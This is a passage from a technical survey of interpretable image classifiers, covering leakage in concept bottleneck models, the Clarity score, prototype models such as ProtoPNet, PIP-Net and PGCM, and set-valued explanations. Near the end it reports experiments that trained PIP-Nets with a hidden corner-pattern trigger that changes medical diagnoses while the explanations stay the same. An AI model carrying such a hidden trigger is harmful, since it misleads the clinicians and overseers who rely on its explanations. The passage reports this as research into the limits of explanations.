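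Parisini and colleagues also trained CBMs with different amounts of leakage and compared the scores with this loss of accuracy. On CUB, the correlation was 0.72 for CTL and 0.67 for ICL, compared with 0.44 for an older measure, the oracle impurity score. On a skin-lesion dataset, the correlations were 0.49, 0.41 and −0.06, respectively. The new scores are clearly better than the old one, but a correlation of 0.49 is too low to predict reliably how a particular model will respond to corrections.

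A drop in accuracy when true concept labels replace the predicted concept scores is strong evidence of leakage. A model can leak and still respond well to these corrections, so the lack of a drop is only weak evidence against leakage.

Leakage increased in these experiments when the weight on the concept loss was too small, the concept scores could express more than the yes-or-no labels, the concept list was incomplete, or the label predictor was too simple for the task. The last cause matters for sparse CBMs because they nearly always use a linear label predictor. If the class depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum can't express, joint training can encode that combination in the concept scores. Freezing the concept layer before training the label predictor, as M-CBM does, prevents this, though graded scores can still carry extra information.

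Both scores depend on which concept labels are treated as true. Parisini and colleagues' classifier reached 100% accuracy on CUB from the true concept labels alone, which is possible only because the cleaned labels are the same for every picture of a species. A model that recognised the species and looked up its labels would therefore have a CTL of zero without detecting any of the concepts in the picture.

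### Shuffling the concept labels

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses another test, which doesn't require estimating mutual information. The concept labels are shuffled among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might get the labels of an apple, and the model is retrained. The labels keep their frequencies and realistic combinations but no longer contain any information about the picture. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts to classify images, its accuracy should then be no better than chance.

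The latent class CBM groups common combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept also updates the others. This link might have created a new path for leakage. Park therefore compared the model with a hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no values to the label predictor; a stochastic CBM, which models correlations between graded scores; and Label-free CBM. The comparison used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so chance accuracy is 1%.

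| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

Label-free CBM reached 64.8% with the correct labels, so shuffling did not reduce its accuracy. Its label predictor receives 892 graded scores, which can preserve the backbone's features just as scores for random words can.

The result counts less against Label-free CBM than it seems to, because Park had to disable the model's learnability filter, which would have removed every shuffled concept. The test proves that this model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are meaningful, but not that the concepts in a normally filtered model are meaningless. The test also does not cover very sparse models. Oikarinen and colleagues' standard settings leave 25 to 35 weights per class, and random words also worked well for M-CBM on CUB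 in that range.

Correcting concept values supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Park set 50 of the 143 concepts to the values given by the labels. The hard CBM's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%, while Label-free CBM's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. The correction method could explain some of that fall. Label-free CBM's graded scores have no natural value for "present", so Park used the average score of the training images with the same label.

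### Comparing active concepts with human labels

Leakage scores measure information, but a user who reads "red breast" in an explanation mainly wants to know whether the bird has one. Concept precision answers this. It is the share of the concepts switched on for an image that are truly present in it. Panousis and Marcos combine it with accuracy and sparsity in one score, Clarity, which is the harmonic mean of the three:

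Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP).

S is the share of concepts that are off for the average image, P is the concept precision and A is the accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest of the three, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts.

The table shows how the score is calculated for two models on CUB. The first gets its concept scores from a predictor trained on CUB's attribute labels and selects concepts with Bernoulli gates. The second uses CLIP's similarity scores and L0 gates.

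| | Trained predictor, Bernoulli gates | CLIP scores, L0 gates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| Sparsity (S) | 0.966 | 0.837 |
| Concept precision (P) | 0.538 | 0.153 |
| 3SPA | 1.208 | 0.320 |
| PA + SA + SP | 1.685 | 0.952 |
| Clarity | 0.72 | 0.33 |

These rounded inputs give 0.336 for the second model, while Panousis and Marcos list 0.33. An ordinary average would be 0.76 for the first model and 0.61 for the second, a much smaller difference.

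The first model switches on about 11 of the 312 attributes for a typical bird, and about six of them are right. The second switches on about 51, and about eight are right. Two birds that Panousis and Marcos use as examples have 28 and 30 attributes in the human labels. Choosing attributes at random for such birds would give a precision of 9% or 10%, so the second model's 15% is only slightly better than guessing. The second model still classifies birds more accurately than the first, by almost six percentage points.

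CLIP is the main reason for the low precision. Its ROC-AUC for CUB's attributes was 54.0% with a smaller version and only slightly higher with a larger one, compared with 88.2% and 85.9% for the trained predictor. With Bernoulli gates and the smaller version, however, class accuracy was almost the same whether the concept scores came from CLIP (69.7%) or the trained predictor (69.6%). CLIP's ROC-AUC was higher, at about 74%, on SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 attributes. CLIP seems to recognise broad properties of a scene more easily than details such as the colour of a bird's wing.

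Panousis and Marcos also gave some older methods CUB's attributes as their concepts.

| Model on CUB | Accuracy | Concept precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor, scores above a threshold | 61.7% | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Trained predictor, top 32 concepts | 60.7% | 54.7% | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 10.9% | 0.25 |

The plain thresholded model has the highest precision in the table and also beats the Bernoulli model's 53.8%. Its Clarity is lower than the Bernoulli model's only because it classifies fewer birds correctly. Label-free and post-hoc CBMs normally use their own large concept lists, so a fixed list of 312 bird attributes may put them at a disadvantage.

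Many papers report the share of all yes-or-no concept predictions that are correct, which is a poor substitute for precision. If a bird has 30 of 312 attributes, a model that switches every concept off gets 90% of the predictions right. Panousis and Marcos found that two models with L1 gates scored 88.2% and 89.1% by this measure, though their precisions were 18.1% and 44.4%.

### What Clarity leaves out

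Clarity requires a human label for every concept in every test image, so the experiments use only CUB and SUN, and nobody can compute the score directly for M-CBM's discovered concepts. Panousis and Marcos suggest but have not tested substitutes, such as removing a feature from an image with a generative model and checking whether the concept switches off. Errors in the human labels can also lower the model's measured precision, for example when it correctly predicts "crest" but the annotator missed the crest.

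The equal weights are a choice, and a doctor, for example, might care far more about precision than about a short list. Clarity tracked users' trust under many different weightings, but this result doesn't determine which weighting suits a particular use.

Equal weights also don't give the components equal influence, because sparsity is close to 1 in most of these models. If the Bernoulli model switched on 50 concepts per bird instead of 11, with the same accuracy and precision, its explanations would be almost five times as long, but its Clarity would fall only from 0.72 to 0.69. The effect would be even smaller with a larger concept list, because 50 active concepts out of 5,000 give a sparsity of 0.99. A builder who wants short explanations should therefore limit the number of active concepts first, then compare Clarity within that limit.

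Precision also ignores concepts that are present but switched off. This is deliberate, since a short explanation can't list everything, but a model could therefore score well by always choosing easy concepts that give little information about the species.

### How much of the accuracy on CUB the concepts can explain

Clarity uses CUB's labels for individual images, whereas most CBMs train on cleaned labels that are the same for every image of a species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators had been most certain about raised agreement to just 84%, so careless annotation is not the main cause of the disagreement.

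A model that described exactly what the annotators saw in each picture would match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time. Park reports a concept accuracy of about 95% for an ordinary hard CBM and 96% for the latent class CBM, levels a model can reach only by predicting what is typical of the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then asked how well the concepts alone can identify a species. They trained several classifiers on the human concept labels for individual images, without the images themselves. The best one, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. Papers on CBMs commonly report more than 70%.

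The 37.5% is a reference point that a model could exceed. The human labels are noisy, and a yes-or-no label can't record that a wing is slightly darker than usual, which a network might detect. M-CBM's own 278 concepts may also separate the species better than CUB's attributes do. Still, noise and shades of colour would have to explain a very large gap.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each feature could depend on, whether the concepts shared features, and whether the class loss also trained the concept scores. The size of the image region mattered most. When they replaced the ordinary backbone with one whose features each depend on a small patch, the accuracy of a classifier using the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% from the human labels. Adding the class loss raised accuracy again but made the concepts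 less accurate. Most of the extra information seems to come from the bird as a whole or its surroundings, although small patches don't guarantee that a score depends on the right body part.

The same researchers examined concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. They could not reconstruct a CEM's predictions from the concept scores it displays, because the vectors contained class information that the scores lacked. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which CEMs on CUB stayed just as accurate after the experimenters removed up to 90% of the concepts.

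Saralajew and colleagues conclude that small differences in accuracy on CUB mean little. By that standard, M-CBM's 4.6-point lead over the VLG-CBM variant on CUB is weaker evidence than its 10-point lead over Label-free CBM on ImageNet. However, the ImageNet lead disappears when the open annotator is used.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that useful CBMs often need some leakage because their concept lists are incomplete, although most of this research treats leakage as a defect. A list is complete if the image adds no information about the class once all the concepts are known. Real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. If "scales" is missing from a list for animals, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise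 reptiles. Few users will accept a large loss of accuracy, so the missing information has to reach the label predictor in some other way.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model's internal representation keeps the class information that the concepts lack and stores the information about each concept in a separate part. A person can then correct a concept without erasing everything else. To encourage both properties, training adds a loss term for the class prediction made after the true concept values replace the predicted ones.

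The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM had 500 extra unnamed values in its bottleneck, and an independently trained CBM had none.

| | Hybrid CBM with the extra loss term | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid model predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model, and its accuracy rose further when the experimenter corrected its concept predictions. Corrections did not help a hybrid model trained without the extra loss term. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each class. On average, the hybrid and independent models had 4.3 of the five in common. Two independent models with different random starts had 4.5 in common, while the independent model and a hybrid trained without the extra term had only 2.0. By the usual measures, the leaky model was as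 interpretable as the independent model and far more accurate.

Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from incomplete lists. They consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based model if no classifier can predict the class well from the true concepts and no further concept labels are available. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the model's score for the grade also encodes signs of spreading, a doctor can't see the real reason for the recommendation or safely correct the grade.

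Espinosa Zarlenga would answer that a model without leakage can't use the spread, so its explanation is just as incomplete and its recommendation is worse. But the doctor would at least know that the recommendation didn't reflect the spread, and could allow for it. With the leaky model, the doctor wouldn't know whether the spread had already influenced the recommendation.

Saralajew and colleagues agree with the defence that CUB's concepts are incomplete and that extra accuracy is not always a fault. But they think nobody can call leakage benign without knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the concept scores still depend on visible evidence for the concepts. A high concept ROC-AUC on CUB doesn't establish this, because a model can achieve it by recognising the species.

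Comparing only the five largest weights can also miss the combined effect of the hybrid model's 500 unnamed values, whose small weights can add up. The independent model reached only 47.6% accuracy with the same 22 concepts, so the unnamed values probably decide many of the hybrid model's predictions. Computing their share of each class score would show how many.

A short explanation can still be honest if the extra information is in separate unnamed values. It can include a line for their total contribution, so the user can see when they outweigh the named concepts. But if the extra information is hidden in the score for "crest", it will appear in the explanation as evidence of a crest.

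## Explaining the whole model with class weights and prototype images

A global explanation of a CBM combines class weights with example images. The weights link each class to a short list of named concepts, and the images let a person check what the model responds to for each concept. The weights are exact, but people have to infer a concept's meaning from the images.

### Drawing and comparing classes

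De Santis and colleagues draw M-CBM's weights as Sankey diagrams, with bands running from concepts on the left to classes on the right. Wider bands mean larger weights. In the ImageNet model at an NCC of 5, "modem" and "radio" share concepts for ports or switches and for antennas. Anyone who knows the two devices can see that the main differences are sensible, since indicator lights count towards "modem" and control knobs count towards "radio".

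The skin-lesion model has a longer list of concepts for ordinary moles than for dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the dataset's very unequal class sizes could explain this. A short list can therefore mean that the model had few examples to learn from rather than that the class is simple.

A reader can compare two classes by subtracting one class's concept weights from the other's. A concept with the same weight for both classes adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which score is higher. The differences for the invented bird model are as follows.

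| Concept | Cardinal weight | Tanager weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Black wings | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Conical bill | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red breast | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Red breast has the largest weight for cardinal but does the least to separate cardinals from tanagers. The list of weights for a single class is therefore a poor guide to how the model distinguishes that class from a similar one.

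The size of a weight can also mislead because weights apply to standardised scores, which are very high for rare concepts when they are present. A yes-or-no concept that occurs in half of the images has a standardised score of 1 when present, while one that occurs in 1% of the images has a score of about 10. With a weight of 0.1, the rare concept would add 1.0 to the class score, twice as much as the common concept would with a weight of 0.5. De Santis and colleagues include only weights above 0.1 in size in their diagrams, which could leave out rare concepts with large contributions, though the effect is probably smaller for M-CBM because its scores are graded. Ranking concepts by their average contribution on images of the class avoids the problem.

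### Choosing images for a concept

A label such as "control knobs" is reliable only to the extent that the concept's score matches it, so each concept in the diagram needs images. The basic method is to run the model on a collection of images, rank them by the concept's score and display the top ones as the concept's prototypes.

The choice of image collection matters because the top images can only come from that collection. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) cites Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that using a different collection can change concept-based explanations considerably.

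The ten highest-scoring images may also come from just one or two classes. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead shows one training image for every class that uses the feature, which makes it easier to see whether the classes have a property in common.

Without a mark on the active region, a photograph of a cardinal could equally illustrate "crest", "red" or "bird". Norrenbrock and colleagues draw a red square around the point where the feature is most active, which leaves the picture's colours visible. The square shows only roughly what the feature responds to, because in a deep network a feature's value at one point can depend on much of the surrounding picture.

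Near misses, which are images that resemble the top ones but have low scores, help to show what a concept means. M-CBM's naming step uses similar contrasting examples. Suppose the top images for "crest" are all cardinals. If red birds without crests score low and grey birds with crests score high, the name is probably right. If the red birds score high and the grey ones score low, the concept is really "red".

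Replacing prototype images that were chosen after training changes the explanation but not the predictions, so a favorable selection can hide a bad concept. Some models avoid this by using the prototypes to compute their predictions.

### Prototypes inside the computation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the best-known model of this type, ProtoPNet. Its backbone turns a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between a prototype and the closest patch, their similarity is

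log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive constant. With ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the class scores. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

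Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, using a loss that is lower when an image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and higher when it has patches close to prototypes of other classes. The second stage moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that it corresponds to part of a real photograph. The third refits the last layer. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes.

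These prototypes have no names, and a model for 200 species has 2,000 of them to inspect. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) also criticise the assumption that images of a class share the same parts. In their clip-art example, one class contains every picture with a sun or a dog. A model with few prototypes could learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, because both indicate the same class.

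PIP-Net gives each image patch a set of probabilities, one per prototype, that add up to 1. A prototype's presence score is its highest probability on any patch. To score a class, the model multiplies each presence score by that class's weight for the prototype and adds the results. Most weights are zero, and none are negative. This works like a scoring sheet, and the prototypes and weights together form the global explanation.

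To discourage mixed prototypes, PIP-Net first trains without class labels on pairs of altered versions of the same image. The alterations are mild enough that a person would still find the two versions similar. For each patch, the loss is

−log(z′ · z″),

where z′ and z″ are the patch's probabilities in the two versions. With two prototypes, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of 0.30. If both versions have (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.69 even though they agree, so training favours assigning each patch clearly to one prototype. A second term encourages the model to use every prototype, since it could otherwise assign all patches to the same one.

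This training does not guarantee clear prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that lack conceptual clarity. Nauta and colleagues also designed PIP-Net to abstain when an image contains no familiar parts, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this. Their PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone x-rays treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

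### Named concepts with their own prototypes

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net connect prototypes directly to classes. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, put named concepts in between. Their Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and nose of a face.
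2. An encoder compares each part with every prototype and turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has its own list of concept probabilities, and the part receives their weighted average.
4. The model rounds the result to yes or no for each concept and predicts the class from these values.

Suppose a bird's breast matches a red prototype with probability 0.8 and an orange one with probability 0.2. If "red" has a probability of 0.95 for the first prototype and 0.10 for the second, the probability of "red" for the breast is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, so the model switches "red" on.

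The global explanation is a table, which Colamonaco and colleagues call the concept alignment table, with a picture of each prototype and its concepts. A person can check in each row whether the picture contains the listed concepts. Collecting all the prototypes for one concept shows what the concept covers. In the model for faces, for example, the prototypes for brown hair had different hairstyles, which suggests that hairstyle doesn't matter for that concept.

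To match each prototype to a picture, the program replaces it halfway through training with the most similar part of a real training image. During training, the model also computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain information that the picture lacks.

Colamonaco and colleagues compared PGCM with an ordinary CBM on three datasets. ColorMNIST+ contains pairs of coloured handwritten digits, and the task is to add them. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The concept figures are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to images with and without the concept.

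| Dataset | Concepts, CBM | Concepts, PGCM | Task, CBM | Task, PGCM | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST+ | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 30 |
| CelebA | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 120 |
| CUB | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 350 |

The prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly, and they let people correct what a concept means throughout the model. To test this, the experimenters gave 30% of the 3s in the ColorMNIST+ training images the label 1, and 30% of the 4s the label 8. As a result, some prototypes in the table had the wrong digit. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, while correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary CBM has no table to edit. However, a wrong label such as "pointy nose" would be much harder to spot than a 3 labelled "1".

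The evidence is weaker for birds. On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues did not divide the photographs into parts, so each prototype represents a whole image. A picture of a whole bird beside a list of attributes doesn't show which region the model used for "crest". With 350 prototypes for 200 species, the model could also recognise a similar bird and copy its attributes. The prototypes are built from a pretrained network's features instead of pixels, so their vectors can contain information a person would not see in the photograph.

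PGCM's label predictor in these experiments had several layers, so nobody could draw its class weights as a simple diagram. A sparse linear layer could replace it, but the accuracy of that combination is unknown. Colamonaco and colleagues did not test whether people find misaligned concepts with the table. More prototypes improved accuracy in their experiments but would make the table take longer to check.

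### Features with several meanings

A feature's top images can all look alike even if the feature responds to two different things. If a feature scores 9 on gulls and only 6 on sparrows, the ten highest-scoring images may all be gulls. QPM's features are prone to this because each one has to be used for many classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a feature that QPM assigned to both white seabirds and sparrows.

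Their new method, MonoQPM, splits such features without retraining the network. It treats each feature separately:

1. Collect the correctly classified training images of every class that uses the feature.
2. For each image, record how much of each channel in the network's earlier layers is active. Gulls and sparrows may produce the same final value through different channels.
3. Compress each record to a single number in a way that separates the classes as well as possible.
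4. Fit a mixture of bell curves to these numbers, and treat each curve as one concept.
5. Assign each class to the concepts that its images match. With two concepts, the average probability of a match has to be at least 25%.

The number of curves, m, is the one that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

(3m − 1) · ln n − 2 · ln L,

where n is the number of images and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curves. The first term penalises extra curves. For a feature with 20 species and 30 images of each, n is 600, and a second curve adds 3 · ln 600, or about 19, to the penalty. MonoQPM therefore splits the feature only if the second curve raises ln L by more than 9.6. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that the improvement was usually far above what statisticians consider very strong evidence.

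Before the split, a gull in the picture also raises the scores of the sparrow classes that share the feature. MonoQPM removes this increase for classes that don't have the concept. The change is designed to keep the winning class the same, so its benefit must appear among the other classes.

To test the splits against a known answer, Norrenbrock and colleagues combined CUB's 200 bird species with 196 car models into a dataset called CUBCars. Birds and cars share almost no visual concepts apart from colour. QPM had only 50 features for the 396 classes, and many features were used for both birds and cars. The researchers compared MonoQPM with a simple alternative that groups classes by their weights in the original dense network. In this test, the alternative produced an average of three groups per feature.

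| ResNet-50 models | QPM | Simple grouping | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class similarity, CUBCars | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Class similarity, CUB | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Fuzziness, CUBCars | 3.82 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| Fuzziness, CUB | 2.75 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Fuzziness, ImageNet | 20.46 | 17.0 | 16.45 |

On CUBCars, class similarity is the average share of class pairs within a feature or concept that are both birds or both cars. MonoQPM separated birds from cars perfectly, also with two other backbones. On CUB, where class similarity compares the species' human-labelled attributes, MonoQPM improved on QPM only slightly and did worse than the simple grouping. Birds and cars are easy to tell apart, so the perfect result doesn't show that the method can separate finer meanings, such as two kinds of wing pattern.

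Fuzziness measures how plausible the wrong classes remain when a model outputs a set of possible classes instead of one, and lower is better. For example, when the sets must contain the right class for 88% of ImageNet images, MonoQPM's sets are on average 66% as large as QPM's. But the simple grouping did almost as well, and it puts similar classes together by design. The smaller sets are therefore evidence that the features were mixed, but not that MonoQPM found exactly the right meanings.

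MonoQPM found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature on CUB and 4.9 on ImageNet, which is a good reason to inspect images from every class that uses a feature before naming it. The concepts still have no names, and some may have none that people would recognise.

### When people and models disagree about similarity

Prototype explanations also assume that images the model treats as similar look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption and its converse on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

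In one experiment, researchers took images of birds that the model had classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range. They chose the noise so that a prototype of a bird's head would match the stomach instead. The model still recognised the species, but its explanation was clearly wrong because it matched the head prototype to the stomach with very high similarity scores.

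In the other experiment, which needed no specially designed noise, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with heavily compressed JPEG files for half of the species. When they replaced a compressed test image with the original, the similarity to its best prototype fell sharply, although the two pictures looked nearly the same. Accuracy also fell. The model had evidently learned that compression marks indicate certain species, but its explanations still highlighted parts of the bird.

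Norrenbrock and colleagues cite a large user study by Kim and colleagues (2022) as further evidence that people can't predict which patches such models will treat as similar.

Baniecki and Biecek took ProtoViT, a newer prototype model that classifies the birds in CUB, and replaced each of its prototypes with the most similar piece of a car photograph. They then trained the model further. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of bird species that are not in CUB.

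| ProtoViT backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The models lost between 1.5 and 6.7 points of accuracy but still identified most birds by their similarity to cars. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes linked orange birds to orange cars and black wings to black car doors. The result resembles the earlier tests in which CBMs kept their accuracy with random words. The last layer probably used the prototypes as reference points to identify the species, whatever the images showed.

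Baniecki and Biecek warn that when people are told in an explanation that two things are alike, they tend to look for a likeness. A person who sees two small round patches may accept the match without noticing that one is a headlight. With real bird prototypes, the same habit would make a wrong explanation even harder to detect.

### Replies to the criticism

In the car experiment, people with full access to the model deliberately manipulated it. The experiment proves that a prototype model can be accurate with meaningless prototypes, but not that normally trained models have them. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise describe their work as a call for caution and accept that prototypes are often useful. They found that adding altered images to the training data, including ones with adversarial noise, made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

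Other researchers try to make the similarity between patches and prototypes easier to understand. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much different visual characteristics contribute to a match. A match that seems to be based on shape might depend on colour. Nauta and colleagues address the same problem by training PIP-Net on altered images. PIP-Net also has no step that replaces prototypes with training patches, so the car manipulation does not apply to it directly.

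Baniecki and Biecek consider CBMs safer than prototype models because labelled concepts restrict what the model can learn, and a person can compare a concept's name with the picture. But they had not attacked a CBM, and labels only help if the concept scores reflect the labelled concepts. PGCM adds pictures to the labels, but it still uses a neural network to match image parts to prototypes. A reader can use its table to confirm that a prototype has a crest, but not that the model matches new birds to that prototype because of their crests.

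Building prototypes into the computation guarantees only that the score depends on the distance to a particular patch. A person still has to find out what that distance measures. Images chosen after training have a similar limitation, but they can be used with any CBM, including one with a sparse last layer.

### What a sound global explanation should include

For each class, the explanation should list the main concepts with their signed weights and average contributions and state how much of the total the list omits. It should also show how the class's weights differ from those of the classes the model most often confuses with it.

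Each concept needs its own entry. The entry for "crest" in a bird model would include the number of species for which the model uses the concept, one marked photograph from each species (or from a varied sample if there are too many), and several near misses. It would also include how well the concept's score agrees with hand labels on new images.

The entry should also report how the score changes when images are edited, the test that Stammer and colleagues recommend for discovered units. Removing the crest should lower the score, while replacing the background or compressing the file more should barely change it. Unedited photographs are a weaker test of whether the score depends on the crest, because crested birds usually differ from other birds in several ways at once.

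Even this can miss behaviour that the images never trigger. In another experiment, Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to change their medical diagnosis when a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while giving nearly the same explanation with and without the pattern. The pattern changed between 75% and 91% of the diagnoses, depending on the model and dataset. The prototype images didn't show this behaviour because none of them contained the pattern.

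## Explaining one prediction with concept contributions and saliency maps

A local explanation of a CBM has to cover two steps, from image to concepts and from concepts to class. A list of concept contributions explains the second step exactly. The first step is a black box, usually explained with saliency maps, which are much weaker evidence.

### Contributions and edits

For the photograph in the invented bird model, subtracting the contributions to tanager from those to cardinal explains why the model chose cardinal.

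| Concept | Contribution to cardinal | Contribution to tanager | Lead for cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Crest | 2.25 | −1.5 | 3.75 |
| Conical bill | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black wings | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.75 | 0.5 | 6.25 |

Red breast contributes most to cardinal, but crest accounts for 60% of the lead over tanager.

Editing a score tests the same point. If the crest score changes from 1.5 to −1.5 and everything else stays the same, cardinal gets 4.0 − 2.25 + 0.5 = 2.25 and tanager gets 3.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.5, so the model outputs "tanager". The decision flips once the crest score falls below −1.0. At zero, cardinal would still win by 4.5 to 2.0.

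De Santis and colleagues report a case in which their skin-lesion model, M-CBM, wrongly classified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero changed the output to the correct class. This shows that the concept was decisive for this image, but not why the concept predictor detected the nests.

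Editing the crest score changes only that concept, but a photograph of a bird without a crest might also produce different scores for other concepts. The flip to "tanager" therefore shows how the last layer responds to the edit, and the model might not predict "tanager" for such a photograph.

### Putting negative numbers into words

The "NOT" that marks a negative score in M-CBM's explanations is easy to misread as "absent", and it hides whether the weight is positive or negative. It is clearer to describe the score first and then its effect on a class:

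- "Less sign of black wings than in an average picture, which lowers tanager by 1.0" (negative score, positive weight).
- "A crest, which lowers tanager by 1.5" (positive score, negative weight).
- "Less sign of a crest than in an average picture, which raises tanager by 1.5" (negative score, negative weight, after the edit above).

If the model has class offsets, the explanation also needs a line for them, or the concept contributions will not add up to the class score.

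### Predicting a set of classes

When the concepts in a picture fit several classes about equally well, listing only the contributions to the predicted class makes the decision look more certain than it was. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) extends QPM to show how far the evidence narrows down the classes. As in QPM, each class normally has five of 50 unnamed features. CHiQPM also requires many similar classes to share all but one of their features, and replaces negative feature values with zero, so a missing feature adds nothing.

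The explanation of an image is a tree that orders each class's features from most to least active in that image. Classes whose lists begin with the same features share a branch. One example uses a smaller model with three features per class and a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird whose pale red eye is hard to see. Two features shared by five species of black bird are clearly active. The feature that responds to the red eye is almost inactive, so the model outputs the group of black birds instead of one species.

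CHiQPM decides how large the group should be using conformal prediction, a general method for producing sets that contain the right class with a chosen frequency. The builder sets aside labelled calibration images and computes a misfit score for each one, which measures how badly the true class fits the image. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the value that 90% of these scores fall at or below. The set for a new image contains every class whose misfit score is at or below the threshold.

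In its simplest version, CHiQPM's misfit score for a class is minus the sum of the activations of the features that the class shares with the predicted class, counting from the top of the tree. Suppose the predicted class has features with activations of 4.0, 3.0 and 0.2. A class that shares the top two scores −7.0, and a class that shares only the top one scores −4.0. With a threshold of −6.0, only the first of these joins the predicted class in the set. The full version also counts the feature at which a class branches off, and limits how far up the tree the set can reach.

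The table compares the average number of bird species per set with the averages from two standard methods applied to the same model. THR applies a threshold to the class probabilities, and APS is designed to maintain the intended coverage for difficult images too.

| Target coverage on CUB | CHiQPM's own sets | THR | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 92.5% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
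| 95% | 9.1 | 2.4 | 11.3 |

Judged by CUB's attributes, the species in CHiQPM's sets are more similar to each other than those in the other methods' sets, and the tree shows why they belong together. At 95% coverage, however, this gives the user almost seven extra species to consider. The coverage is also only an average over images like the calibration images, so it can be much lower for a particular species.

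When CHiQPM has to choose a single class, it is 85.3% accurate on CUB and 75.3% on ImageNet, slightly better than QPM. An extra loss term keeps the trees small by reducing the share of active features from 40% to 22% without lowering accuracy on CUB. But users have to use heatmaps to work out what each feature means.

### Grad-CAM for a concept score

A saliency map for the concept "crest" is supposed to show which parts of the photograph produced the crest score. The most common method is Grad-CAM. It uses a late layer of the network, which represents the image as a coarse grid with a feature vector F(p) at each position p. Grad-CAM computes how much a small increase in each feature would change the concept score and averages this over the grid to get one weight per feature. It then adds up the weighted features at each position and replaces negative sums with zero.

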